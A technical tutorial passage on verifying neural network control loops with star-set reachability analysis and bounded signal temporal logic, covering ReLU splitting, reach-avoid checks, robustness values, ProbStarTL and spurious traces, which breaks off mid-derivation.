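# Verifying temporal logic and probabilistic properties of neural network control loops with star sets

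## Control loops, star sets and what a reach-avoid check answers

A neural network control loop consists of a physical system, called the plant, and a neural network that controls it. For example, a trained network might control a car's brakes. Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning or by imitating an older controller, and usually test them in simulation, which covers only the starting conditions they try. The goal of verification is to prove that the loop meets its requirement from every starting condition within stated bounds.

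Reachability analysis is one way to obtain such a proof. It computes the set of all states the loop can be in at each time. This requires a representation of infinite sets of states that doesn't become too large or too imprecise as the sets pass through the network and the plant. Star sets are one such representation. They came from the analysis of large linear systems, and Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended them to neural networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

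Two tools implement most of this work. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a MATLAB toolbox that computes reachable sets of networks and of control loops. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a Python tool that also handles probabilities and timed requirements.

### One cycle of the loop

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At step k the network receives the state x(k), or some measurement of it, and computes a control u(k). The plant applies that control for one period and arrives at x(k+1), which goes back to the network. For a linear plant the update is

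x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

with fixed matrices A and B. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, worked with an emergency braking system of this kind. Its state is the distance to an obstacle and the speed of the car, and its control is the acceleration. In each step of 1/15 of a second the distance shrinks by the speed times the step length, and the speed changes by the acceleration times the step length.

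The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The activation function here is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when its input to the ReLU is positive. The ReLU's kink at zero is the only nonlinearity in the loop and causes nearly all the difficulty.

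### Star sets

A star set has three ingredients: a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the basis vectors, and a system of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on a vector α of predicate variables. The star ⟨c, V, Cα ≤ d⟩ stands for the set

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

Every bounded convex polyhedron can be described this way. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has c = 0, the identity matrix for V, and the inequalities −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The latest version of the MATLAB tool, described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), uses the same template for images, video and graphs.

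Three operations carry the whole analysis.

- **Affine map.** The image of the star under y = Wx + b is ⟨Wc + b, WV, Cα ≤ d⟩. The inequalities stay as they were, so the cost is that of a matrix multiplication.
- **Intersection with a half-space.** To keep only the points with Hx ≤ g, add the row (HV)α ≤ g − Hc to the inequalities. The centre and the basis vectors stay as they were.
- **Emptiness test.** The star is empty exactly when no α satisfies Cα ≤ d. A linear program, the standard problem of optimising a linear function under linear inequalities, settles this. The same kind of program finds the smallest and largest value of any coordinate over the star.

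Mapping the same square by y = x₁ + x₂ gives the star with centre 0, basis [1 1] and the same inequalities, which is the interval from −2 to 2. To check whether y can reach 3, we intersect this star with y ≥ 3, which adds the constraint −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −3. No point of the square satisfies it, so y cannot reach 3. For 1.5, the added constraint is −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1.5, which holds on a small triangle of α values near the corner (1, 1), so y can reach 1.5. Because the map leaves the α variables unchanged, a constraint on the output is also a constraint on the input, and the α values in the triangle are the coordinates of the inputs that produce y ≥ 1.5.

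The same analysis is possible in principle with ordinary polyhedra, which are written as inequalities on x itself. But computing their affine maps takes a lot of computation, and the older polyhedron method repeatedly converted between a list of inequalities and a list of corners.

### Passing a star through ReLU neurons

The affine part of a layer is one application of the map above. The exact method then applies the ReLUs one neuron at a time. For neuron i, it first solves two linear programs to find the minimum l and maximum u of the neuron's input over the star. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves the star unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the neuron outputs zero over the whole star, so the method sets the i-th row of c and V to zero.

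If l < 0 < u, the kink lies inside the set and the method has to split the star. One part contains the points with xᵢ ≥ 0 and passes unchanged. The other contains the points with xᵢ < 0, and the method zeroes its i-th row. With the square as input, the ReLU on x₁ leaves the right half as it is and flattens the left half onto the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The ReLU on x₂ then splits both pieces again, giving a smaller square, two segments and the origin. The segments and the origin lie inside the smaller square, so they add no points to the output set. But each piece has its own inequalities on α, which identify the inputs that take a particular path through the network.

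A network with N neurons can produce 2^N stars in the worst case, but in practice the number is smaller. Tran and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons. For one network and one region of inputs, the exact output set consisted of 421 stars, of which 60 touched the unsafe region. By applying the inequalities of those 60 stars to the input star, they recovered every input in the region that violates the requirement. A simulation can find one such input with little computation, but it cannot show that it has found all of them.

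The over-approximate method avoids splitting. Where l < 0 < u, it introduces a new predicate variable for the neuron's output y and confines it to a triangle around the true ReLU graph:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ xᵢ,  y ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l).

In star notation the last of these becomes −(u/(u − l)) Vᵢα + y ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l), where Vᵢ is the i-th row of V. This form follows from the rule in the 2019 paper's text. The paper's algorithm listing has a different constant on the right, which can make the set empty. The method then zeroes the i-th row of c and V and adds a column to V so that coordinate i equals y. The layer's output remains a single star, with one more variable and three more inequalities for each neuron treated this way.

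The triangle includes outputs that the neuron cannot produce. When xᵢ ranges from −1 to 1, for example, the true output at xᵢ = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.5. This error accumulates over layers, though it is smaller than in methods that need less computation. In 2020 tests by Tran and colleagues on one ACAS Xu requirement, exact analysis proved 42 of the 45 networks safe, and the over-approximate star method proved 29. An abstract-domain method, which keeps only two of the three inequalities and estimates l and u more coarsely, proved none.

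The better method depends on the time available, and it is not always the exact one. Tumlin and colleagues ran both methods on 20 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The exact method settled 11 and ran out of time on nine. The over-approximate method settled 13 and left seven undecided. It averaged 0.69 seconds per problem, compared with 58 seconds for the exact method.

### Closing the loop

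Suppose the state at step k lies in the star ⟨c, V, P⟩, where P abbreviates the inequalities on α. The exact method turns it into one or more control stars ⟨c̃, Ṽ, P̃⟩. Each P̃ contains all of P plus whatever constraints the splits added, so the states that lead to controls in this star are precisely c + Vα with α in P̃. State and control depend on the same α, and the plant equation can therefore add them variable by variable:

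A(c + Vα) + B(c̃ + Ṽα) = (Ac + Bc̃) + (AV + BṼ)α.

The next state set is the star ⟨Ac + Bc̃, AV + BṼ, P̃⟩, or a union of such stars if the network produced several. V gets a zero column for each variable the triangular bound added. A bounded disturbance on the plant adds its own variables in the same way.

A small example will serve from here on. The plant has a single number as its state, and the controller has a single neuron:

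x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k),  u = 2 − 2·ReLU(x + 1),  x(0) = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1.

At the start, x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so the neuron outputs its input unchanged and the control is u = 2 − 2(α + 1) = −2α. The state star has basis 1 and the control star has basis −2, so the next state has basis 1 − 2 = −1, which means x(1) = −α. This state also lies between −1 and 1, so the neuron again outputs its input unchanged. The control is now 2α, which gives x(2) = α, so the state flips its sign at every step.

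If we ignore that x and u share a variable, a state in [−1, 1] and a control in [−2, 2] could sum to anything in [−3, 3]. Feeding that interval back to the controller gives a bound of [−9, 5] after one more step. This growth is entirely an artifact of pairing states with controls that the network never produces for them.

If the set of starts were widened so that α could go down to −1.5, it would include the kink at α = −1. The neuron would be inactive for α < −1, and the control there would be the constant 2. The first step would then yield two stars: x(1) = −α for α ≥ −1, and x(1) = α + 2 for α < −1. Exact analysis carries both forward, and each may split again later.

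The braking system shows both effects at a realistic scale. A second network converts the brake command and the speed into an acceleration, so the analysis has to combine a network's output with a plant state before computing the plant's next state. Tran and colleagues started the car 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The polyhedron and interval methods lost the relation between brake command and speed, and their error bounds grew very large after two steps. Exact star analysis ran for 50 steps, but the number of stars grew and the computation took 831 seconds.

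Their faster scheme took 104 seconds. It computes the control set exactly, but after each step it replaces the resulting stars with the smallest box that contains them. The error stayed near zero for 45 steps and was very small in the last five. For bounding the car's position, the time saved is well worth that error. However, each box is written in new variables, so it loses the link between a state and its starting point. In the one-neuron example, the box around x(1) = −α is the interval [−1, 1], which is exactly the right set, but it no longer shows that a start at 0.7 leads to −0.7. Under the exact scheme, the same α identifies one trajectory at every time step.

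Exact analysis of the loop requires a linear plant in discrete time. For nonlinear plants NNV falls back on over-approximation.

### Avoiding and reaching

The classic use of reachable sets is to show that a control loop avoids unsafe states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, states that the system avoids an unsafe set if the forward reachable set does not intersect it. With stars, the check intersects each star at each step with the half-spaces that define the unsafe set and tests whether the result is empty. In the one-neuron example, let the unsafe states be x ≥ 1.5. At step 1 the condition is −α ≥ 1.5, which no α in [−1, 1] satisfies, and the intersection is also empty at every other step. The interval bound [−3, 3] overlaps the unsafe states, so it could not have shown whether the loop is safe.

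The loop reaches a goal if every reachable state at the chosen step lies in the goal set. Checking this takes the same computation as checking that the loop avoids an unsafe set, except that the part of the reachable set that must be empty is the part outside the goal. A reach-avoid property combines the two conditions, so it holds when no trajectory enters the unsafe set on the way and every trajectory ends in the goal.

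An over-approximation can be enough to prove either half of a reach-avoid property, but not to disprove it. For example, if the larger set misses the unsafe region, the true set must miss it too. NNV therefore reports "safe" or "unsafe" after exact analysis, but "safe" or "uncertain" after over-approximation. If the result is "uncertain", NNV simulates the loop from random starting states to look for a real violation, using 1,000 starts in the 2020 cruise-control tests.

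Reach-avoid tasks remain a standard exercise for closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition, with 12 benchmarks. In one, a robot must avoid a square obstacle for six seconds and be in a goal region at the end. CORA, a tool that uses set representations other than stars, proved this for two controllers. The proof took 2.3 seconds for the controller trained to be robust and 412 seconds for the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second proof succeeded only because CORA split the set of initial states into smaller and smaller pieces.

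Such a proof covers every start in the given set, which no amount of testing does. But it concerns where the loop can be at given times, and many requirements concern order and duration. Some of these are still easy to check. The cart-and-pole benchmark in the same competition requires the cart to be almost centred and the pole almost upright and at rest from second 8 to second 10, so a check can repeat the goal test throughout that window. A rule for a car is harder to check if it requires the car to restore the gap to the vehicle ahead within three seconds whenever it becomes too short, and then keep it for five. The three seconds begin at a different moment on each trajectory, and on some they never begin. A list of regions, one per step, is not enough to determine whether the rule holds. In the one-neuron example, the region is [−1, 1] at every step, just as it would be for a system that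 never moved. The two systems can be distinguished only by the basis, which is 1, −1, 1 over successive steps in the example. Such requirements need a language to state them, such as signal temporal logic (STL), and a check that follows trajectories through the sets.

A reach-avoid check also doesn't measure how likely a violation is. It finds a loop unsafe whether one starting state in the set leads to a violation or all of them do. Tran and colleagues put a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the edges, on the inputs of several ACAS Xu networks that violate their requirements. The probability of a violation was about 0.000009 for one network and requirement and 0.987 for another, though a yes-or-no verifier returns the same verdict for both. They computed these probabilities with ProbStars, which are star sets with a probability distribution on α.

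## Writing the requirement as a bounded temporal formula

A signal temporal logic (STL) formula is true or false of a single trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), and so on. The control loop meets the requirement if the formula is true of every trajectory the loop can produce. Kochdumper and Bak (2023) note in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that temporal logic is already used to specify robot behaviour and to formalise traffic rules on roads and at sea.

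### Syntax and yes/no meaning

The smallest formula is a linear inequality on the state x, pᵀx ≤ q, where p is a vector of coefficients and q is a number. Kochdumper and Bak give the example 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1. Several inequalities joined by "and" describe a convex polyhedron, which can represent a goal region or an obstacle. Linear inequalities also suit star sets, because star sets are easy to intersect with half-spaces.

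Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), which have their usual meanings, and with four temporal operators:

- **Next.** ○φ is true at step k if φ is true at step k+1.
- **Always.** □[a,b] φ is true at step k if φ is true at every step from k+a to k+b.
- **Eventually.** ◇[a,b] φ is true at step k if φ is true at one or more of the steps from k+a to k+b.
- **Until.** φ U[a,b] ψ is true at step k if ψ is true at some step j from k+a to k+b, and φ is true at every step from k to j−1.

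A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Intervals are relative to the step at which an operator is evaluated, so in □[0,20] ◇[0,3] φ, the window of three steps starts afresh at each of the steps 0 to 20. "If φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. STL was designed for continuous time, but here k counts the time steps of the loop, so a formula constrains only the sampled states, and behaviour between samples needs a separate argument.

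Papers define "until" differently. Suppose a braking car must stay at least 10 metres from an obstacle until it stops, and must stop between two and five seconds from now. With 15 steps per second, this is (distance ≥ 10) U[30,75] (speed ≤ 0). Under the definition above, which Kochdumper and Bak also use, the car may be 9.9 metres away at the step when it stops. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) requires the distance condition to hold at that step too. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires it only from the start of the interval, so the car could come too close during the first two seconds without violating the formula. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) swaps the roles of φ and ψ. Anyone moving a formula between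 tools should check which definition each tool uses.

### The robustness value

The yes/no meaning doesn't distinguish a car that misses the required distance by a centimetre from one that hits the obstacle. The robustness value ρ does. For an inequality it is the margin,

ρ(pᵀx ≤ q, k) = q − pᵀx(k),

and the value of a larger formula follows from the values of its parts:

- ρ(¬φ, k) = −ρ(φ, k)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, k) = min(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))
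- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, k) = max(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))
- ρ(○φ, k) = ρ(φ, k+1)
- ρ(□[a,b] φ, k) = the minimum of ρ(φ, j) over j from k+a to k+b
- ρ(◇[a,b] φ, k) = the maximum of ρ(φ, j) over the same steps
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, k) = the maximum, over the same steps j, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, j) and the minimum of ρ(φ, i) for i from k to j−1

"Always" takes the minimum because its worst step decides the verdict, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good step is enough.

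In the one-neuron loop, the state starts at α and flips its sign at every step, so x(0) = α and x(1) = −α. The formula ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) has robustness max(α, −α) = |α|, and □[0,1] (x ≥ 0) has robustness min(α, −α) = −|α|. For α = 0.7, these values are 0.7 and −0.7, so the trajectory satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Neither result would change if every state moved by less than 0.7.

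A positive value implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative value implies that it violates it. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) makes both claims only for strictly positive and strictly negative values. A value of zero does not determine whether the formula holds. At α = 0, for example, the trajectory stays at zero, so it satisfies x ≥ 0 and violates x > 0, yet the value is zero for both formulas. The 2020 paper on smooth robustness equates satisfaction with a positive value, so it counts a trajectory exactly on the boundary as a violation.

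The size of the robustness value depends on how the engineer writes the inequalities. For example, x ≤ 1.5 and 2x ≤ 3 are equivalent, but the second has twice the margin. If a formula combines a limit on distance with a limit on speed, the minimum compares metres with metres per second, which has no physical meaning unless the engineer scales them first. Robustness also differs from probability. Tran and colleagues point out that robustness can be any real number, whereas their own logic produces probabilities. A large robustness value on one trajectory gives no information about how likely that trajectory is.

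### Requirements beyond reach-avoid

A reach-avoid property needs one "always" and one "eventually". Take a robot that must avoid a square obstacle for N steps and be in a goal region at the end. The formula is

□[0,N] ¬(x in the obstacle) ∧ ◇[N,N] (x in the goal).

"In the obstacle" stands for four inequalities joined by "and". Its negation joins the four opposite inequalities by "or", which means the robot is left of the square, right of it, above it or below it.

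*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) treats a requirement as the set of all state sequences that satisfy it, which helps show what such a formula cannot express. If X is the set of all states, the requirement to be in a region A at step M is the product X^M × A × X^(N−M), meaning any states for M steps, then a state in A, then any states again. A reach-avoid property is a product of this kind, with one permitted region for each step. If two sequences satisfy it, then so does any sequence that matches one or the other at each step. "Eventually" over an interval of several steps is a union of products, one for each step at which the visit could happen, and unions don't generally have this property.

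Consider a car whose gap to the vehicle ahead is either short or long enough ("ok"), observed at steps 0, 1 and 2.

The formula □[0,1] (short → ◇[0,1] ok) expresses a response within a deadline. If the gap is short at step 0 or 1, it must be ok by the next step. The sequences (short, ok, short) and (ok, short, ok) both satisfy the formula. Taking steps 0 and 2 from the first and step 1 from the second gives (short, short, short), which violates it.

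The formula ◇[0,1] □[0,1] ok requires a condition to persist. The gap must be ok for two consecutive samples among the first three. The sequences (ok, ok, short) and (short, ok, ok) both satisfy this, but taking the first value from the second sequence and the rest from the first gives (short, ok, short), which does not. No list of permitted regions, one per step, can express either requirement.

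One can still reduce such a requirement to a question about regions by adding memory to the system, such as a timer that starts when the gap becomes short. Kochdumper and Bak describe the general method, which translates the formula into an automaton and runs it alongside the plant. The combined system has both continuous motion and discrete jumps, and they say that reachability analysis of such systems is difficult and often gives very conservative results. This is a reason to leave the plant unchanged and evaluate the formula on its reachable sets.

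The rule that a car must restore a short gap within three seconds and then keep it for five uses both patterns. With times in seconds, it is

□[0,T] (short → ◇[0,3] □[0,5] ok).

### ProbStarTL and the expansion of "until"

StarV computes probabilities for formulas in a smaller language, ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL). Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, a set of slides, gives its grammar as

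φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ○φ | □[a,b] φ,

where μ is an inequality. The missing operators follow from these: φ ∨ ψ is ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and ◇[a,b] φ is ¬□[a,b] ¬φ. Tran and colleagues name "always" and "eventually" as the basic temporal operators instead. The choice doesn't affect what the language can express, since ○φ is the same as □[1,1] φ.

ProbStarTL uses discrete time, so an engineer has to convert seconds into steps. It also requires every interval to be bounded, which rules out requirements with no time limit, such as "the pole stays upright forever" or "every request is eventually answered". Because of these two restrictions, a finite list of reachable sets is enough to evaluate any formula. The evaluation keeps the part of the sets on which the formula is true, so that the probability that it holds can be computed.

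The slides define the effect of negation on sets only for a single inequality, so a "not" in front of a larger formula has to move inwards first. This swaps "and" with "or" and "always" with "eventually". For example, ¬□[0,5] (x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ x₂ ≤ 1) becomes ◇[0,5] (x₁ > 1 ∨ x₂ > 1). The constraints of a star include their boundary, so the strict inequalities have to become x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1, which changes the verdict only for trajectories that touch 1 exactly.

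"Until" is absent from the grammar, and Tran and colleagues evaluate it through an equivalent formula. Because time is discrete and the interval is bounded, we can list every step at which ψ might come true:

φ U[a,b] ψ = the disjunction, over j from a to b, of (□[0,j−1] φ ∧ □[j,j] ψ),

where the first part drops out if j = 0. For the interval [0,2] this is

ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ○φ ∧ ○○ψ).

Under the stricter convention, in which φ must also hold at the step when ψ comes true, □[0,j] replaces □[0,j−1]. The expansion has b − a + 1 alternatives, so the braking requirement over [30,75] has 46. The alternatives can overlap. For example, a trajectory on which φ and ψ are both true at steps 0 and 1 satisfies the first two of the three above. The overlap does not affect a yes/no answer, but adding the probabilities of the alternatives would count such a trajectory more than once.

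### How many steps a formula needs

The horizon of a formula is the number of future steps that can affect its truth. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) defines it as the smallest n such that any two signals that agree from step 0 to step n either both satisfy the formula or both violate it. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives rules for computing it from the structure of the formula. An inequality has horizon 0, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their two subformulas. "Until" over [a,b] adds b to the larger horizon of its two subformulas, so "always" and "eventually" over [a,b] add b to the horizon of the formula inside them, and "next" adds 1.

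The upper bounds of nested windows therefore add up. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) gives the example of ◇[0,5] □[0,10] (x > 0), whose horizon is 5 + 10 = 15. At ten steps per second and with T = 20 seconds, the gap rule has a horizon of 200 + 30 + 50 = 280 steps. The reachable-set trace needs 281 sets because it includes step 0. A trace that stopped at step 200 would lack the later states needed to check any gap that became short near the end.

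The computed number can be larger than the definition requires. For example, the formula ◇[0,5] (x ≤ 1 ∨ x ≥ 0) is true of every signal, so its verdict does not depend on any future state, but the rules give 5. Such an overestimate adds computing time but does not affect correctness.

### When the words and the formula disagree

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) calls it "unrealistic and highly error-prone" to expect developers to write requirements directly in a formal logic. It extends a NASA tool that translates engineers' restricted English into formulas. A published example shows how easily an English requirement and its formula can differ in meaning.

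Tran applies ProbStarTL to adaptive cruise control, in which a network controls a car (the "ego" car) that follows a lead car. The distance between them is safe if it is at least 10 + 1.4 × v_ego, where v_ego is the speed of the ego car. Let u stand for "unsafe", that is, x_lead − x_ego ≤ 10 + 1.4 × v_ego. The safe distance changes with speed, but u is still a linear inequality on the state. The formula on the slides is

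◇[0,T] (u ∧ □[0,5] u).

The English beside it reads: if the distance is unsafe, "the unsafe condition always remains for the next 5 steps". That sentence is an implication, and as a rule for the whole run it would be

□[0,T] (u → □[0,5] u).

The published formula describes an event in which the distance is unsafe at some step up to T and stays unsafe for five more steps. The first u is redundant because □[0,5] already includes the current step, so the formula is true if six samples in a row are unsafe. With T = 10, the horizon is 15, and four trajectories show the difference.

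| Trajectory | Published formula | English sentence as a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at every step | false | true |
| Unsafe at step 3 only | false | false |
| Unsafe at steps 3 to 8 only | true | false |
| Unsafe from step 3 to step 15 | true | true |

The first trajectory satisfies the implication vacuously, because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. Vacuous truth suits the rule about restoring a short gap, since a car that never lets the gap become short has done better than the rule requires. Here, it means that the implication accepts both the best trajectory and the worst. If the distance is unsafe at step 3, the implication requires it to be unsafe at step 4, which in turn extends the requirement to step 9, and so on up to step 15. Taken literally, the English sentence accepts cars that are never too close and cars that become too close and never recover, but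 rejects every car that recovers.

Changing the "and" to an "if" but keeping the "eventually" doesn't repair the formula, because every trajectory satisfies ◇[0,T] (u → □[0,5] u) when T ≥ 5. A violation would require u to be true at every step from 0 to T, but then u is true from step 0 through step 5, which satisfies the formula. A verifier would therefore correctly return a probability of 1 for any controller.

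The published formula is the more useful of the two readings, as long as the reader remembers that it describes unsafe behavior. The probabilities on the slides are all below 0.02, which means that long unsafe episodes are rare. Someone who took the English sentence as the requirement would conclude that at least 98% of trajectories fail it.

Negating the formula turns it into a requirement, for which a high probability is good:

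□[0,T] ◇[0,5] ¬u.

From every step up to T, the distance must be safe again within five steps. This is a response requirement with a deadline, but it is weak, because a car that is unsafe for five samples, safe for one and unsafe for another five satisfies it. To exclude that behaviour, the engineer has to add persistence, for example by replacing ¬u with □[0,10] ¬u, which raises the horizon from T + 5 to T + 15.

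## Checking a formula for every trajectory

A temporal formula is true or false of a single trajectory, but a reachable-set trace describes infinitely many trajectories, so a verifier needs a rule for evaluating the formula on sets. The simplest rule is to test each set as a whole. A verifier that uses this rule never accepts a loop that violates its requirement, but it can reject one that meets it. Working with the predicate variables α instead of the states fixes this problem.

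### The whole-set check

*STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced reachset temporal logic (RTL), whose formulas are true or false of a sequence of reachable sets. Its basic formula is Aϱ, read "all ϱ", which is true at a given time if every state in the reachable set at that time satisfies ϱ. The condition ϱ combines inequalities with "not", "and" and "or" but contains no temporal operators. Larger formulas combine these basic formulas with "and", "or" and temporal operators.

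RTL and STL differ in what "eventually" means. The RTL formula ◇[0,1] Aϱ holds if all states reachable at step 0 satisfy ϱ, or all states reachable at step 1 do. The STL formula ◇[0,1] ϱ holds for the loop if every trajectory satisfies ϱ at step 0 or step 1, and different trajectories may do so at different steps. The RTL formula therefore implies the STL formula, but not the other way round.

Engineers write requirements in STL, so the method has to translate them. It moves every "not" inwards, writes out the temporal operators as "and" and "or" over single times, and rearranges the result into clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or". It then groups the alternatives in each clause by time and puts one A in front of each group. If the reachable set at step 1 is [−1, 1], for example, A(x ≤ 0 ∨ x ≥ 0) is true at that step, but A(x ≤ 0) ∨ A(x ≥ 0)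 is false.

The formula has to be rearranged before the A's are added, as Roehm and colleagues show with (ϱ₀ ∧ ○ϱ₁) ∨ ○ϱ₀. If an A is put before each part of the original formula, the first alternative requires all states at step 1 to satisfy ϱ₁. After rearrangement, the requirement at step 1 is only A(ϱ₀ ∨ ϱ₁), so the check accepts more systems and remains sound.

The rule for different times follows from a splicing argument. Let C(R) be the set of all traces that stay inside the reachable set at every time. Suppose one trace in C(R) fails an alternative about step 0, and another fails an alternative about step 1. A third trace that takes its value at step 0 from the first and its value at step 1 from the second is also in C(R), and it fails both alternatives. So if every trace in C(R) satisfies at least one of the two alternatives, one of them holds for every trace in C(R).

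Roehm and colleagues prove that the translation is sound. If the RTL formula is true of the sets, every trace in C(R) satisfies the STL formula, and so does every trajectory of the system, because C(R) contains them all. For formulas about sampled times, they also prove the converse, but only for C(R). The system may satisfy a formula that some trace in C(R) violates, because C(R) can contain traces that the system never produces, even when the reachable sets are exact.

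Checking the formula adds little computation to reachability analysis. In a driving example, a car crossing a junction must reach position 10 within two time units and keep its speed at or above 10 until then. Computing the reachable sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula on them took another 0.15 seconds.

### Spurious traces

In the one-neuron loop, x(0) = α and x(1) = −α, with α between −1 and 1. For the requirement ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0), the whole-set check tests whether all states satisfy x ≥ 0 at step 0 or all states satisfy it at step 1. Both reachable sets are [−1, 1], which includes negative numbers, so the check fails. Yet every trajectory meets the requirement. For example, a trajectory that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.5, and one that starts at 0.5 already satisfies the inequality.

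The check fails because of traces such as (−0.5, −0.5), which stay inside both sets although the loop cannot produce them. Kochdumper and Bak call these spurious traces. If we plot x(0) against x(1), the loop's trajectories form the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and C(R) is the whole square that has this segment as a diagonal. The requirement fails only in the quarter of the square where both coordinates are negative, and no point of the segment lies in that quarter.

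Both reachable sets here are already exact, so computing them more accurately would not help. The whole-set check loses precision only when a clause uses "or" to join conditions at different times. A formula such as □[0,5] (x ≤ 1) has no such clause, so the check is correct for it when the sets are exact.

In *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, Lercher and Althoff (2024) trace the loss to one step of their soundness proof. The requirement is that each trajectory has a good time, but the whole-set check establishes the stronger condition that a single time is good for all trajectories. They suggest dividing the initial states into parts that behave similarly and analysing each part separately. In the one-neuron loop, this works if we cut at zero, because starts in [0, 1] pass at step 0 and starts in [−1, 0] pass at step 1. But a part with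 zero in its interior always fails, however small it is. If we divide [−1, 1] into thirds and keep dividing the middle part the same way, a failing part always remains.

The method of Roehm and colleagues returns "false" whenever it cannot find a proof, so this result does not show that a trajectory violates the formula. Lercher and Althoff instead use four values. "True" and "false" apply to all trajectories, "unknown" means that the sets are too coarse to decide, and "inconclusive" means that the analysis has not yet computed enough sets.

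One test of both methods used a bouncing ball dropped from a height of about 1. One requirement was that, from some moment in the first 0.1 seconds, the ball keeps falling until its height is below 0.01, within one second. The ball meets this requirement, but the older method returned "false". The four-valued method returned "unknown", then proved the requirement when the time step was cut from 0.01 to 0.002 seconds. The four values also allow the analysis to stop early. For example, checking that the height eventually falls below 0.5 after the first 0.2 seconds, a requirement with no time limit, needed reachable sets only up to 0.4 seconds.

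### Constraints on the shared variables

Star sets provide a more direct remedy than dividing the initial states. On an exact trace without splits, the state at step k is c_k + V_k α, with the same α at every step. The inequality pᵀx(k) ≤ q is therefore equivalent to

(pᵀV_k) α ≤ q − pᵀc_k,

which is a linear constraint on α. Constraints from different steps all apply to the same variables, so we can combine them as the formula prescribes. "And" and "always" become intersections, while "or" and "eventually" become unions. Tran's slides define the meaning of ProbStarTL formulas in this way. The result is the set of α whose trajectories satisfy the formula, and the loop meets the requirement if this set contains every α that the star allows.

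In the example, x(0) ≥ 0 becomes α ≥ 0 and x(1) ≥ 0 becomes α ≤ 0. "Eventually" corresponds to the union {α ≥ 0} ∪ {α ≤ 0}, which covers the whole interval [−1, 1]. This proves the requirement without dividing the initial states.

It is easier to negate the formula, compute the α that violate it, and test whether there are any than to test directly whether a union of polyhedra covers another polyhedron. The negation here is □[0,1] (x < 0), which gives the constraints α < 0 and −α < 0, and no α satisfies both.

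If we relax these strict inequalities to α ≤ 0 and −α ≤ 0, the value α = 0 satisfies both, and the verifier reports a violation that doesn't exist. To avoid this, we can maximise a slack variable s subject to α + s ≤ 0 and −α + s ≤ 0. A real violation exists only if the maximum is positive, and here it is zero, so the requirement holds.

The number of polyhedra can become too large to list. Under the earlier rule, a car must restore a short gap within three seconds and then maintain the restored gap for five. At ten steps per second, a violation is a short gap at some step, followed by at least one short gap in each of 31 overlapping windows of 51 steps. Choosing one step from each window gives 51³¹, or about 10⁵³, combinations for each possible starting step. Most are redundant, since a single short gap can lie in all 31 windows. A practical verifier has to discard redundant and empty combinations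 as it goes, without listing them all.

### Kochdumper and Bak's verifier for linear systems

Kochdumper and Bak built an automatic verifier on this principle. It applies to continuous-time linear systems, ẋ = Ax + Bu, whose input u can vary over time within a given set. These systems contain no neural network. The verifier represents sets as zonotopes, which are star sets whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1.

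**Keeping the dependencies.** The method requires a reachability algorithm that preserves dependencies, meaning that the computed sets give the state at time t as a function of the initial state and the inputs, with a bound on the error. In the paper's algorithm, some variables describe the initial state, and each time step adds new variables for the input during that step. Together, these variables form a vector α, which identifies one initial state and one sequence of inputs. Other variables represent only the error from inputs that change within a step, from the curvature of trajectories between two time points, and from enclosing a convex hull in a zonotope.

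**Moving the error into the bound.** Write the state as c + Gα + Eβ, where β contains the error variables, each between −1 and 1. Let the states that violate some part of the formula be those with Cx ≤ d. A given α might lead to such a state if some β satisfies

CGα + CEβ ≤ d − Cc.

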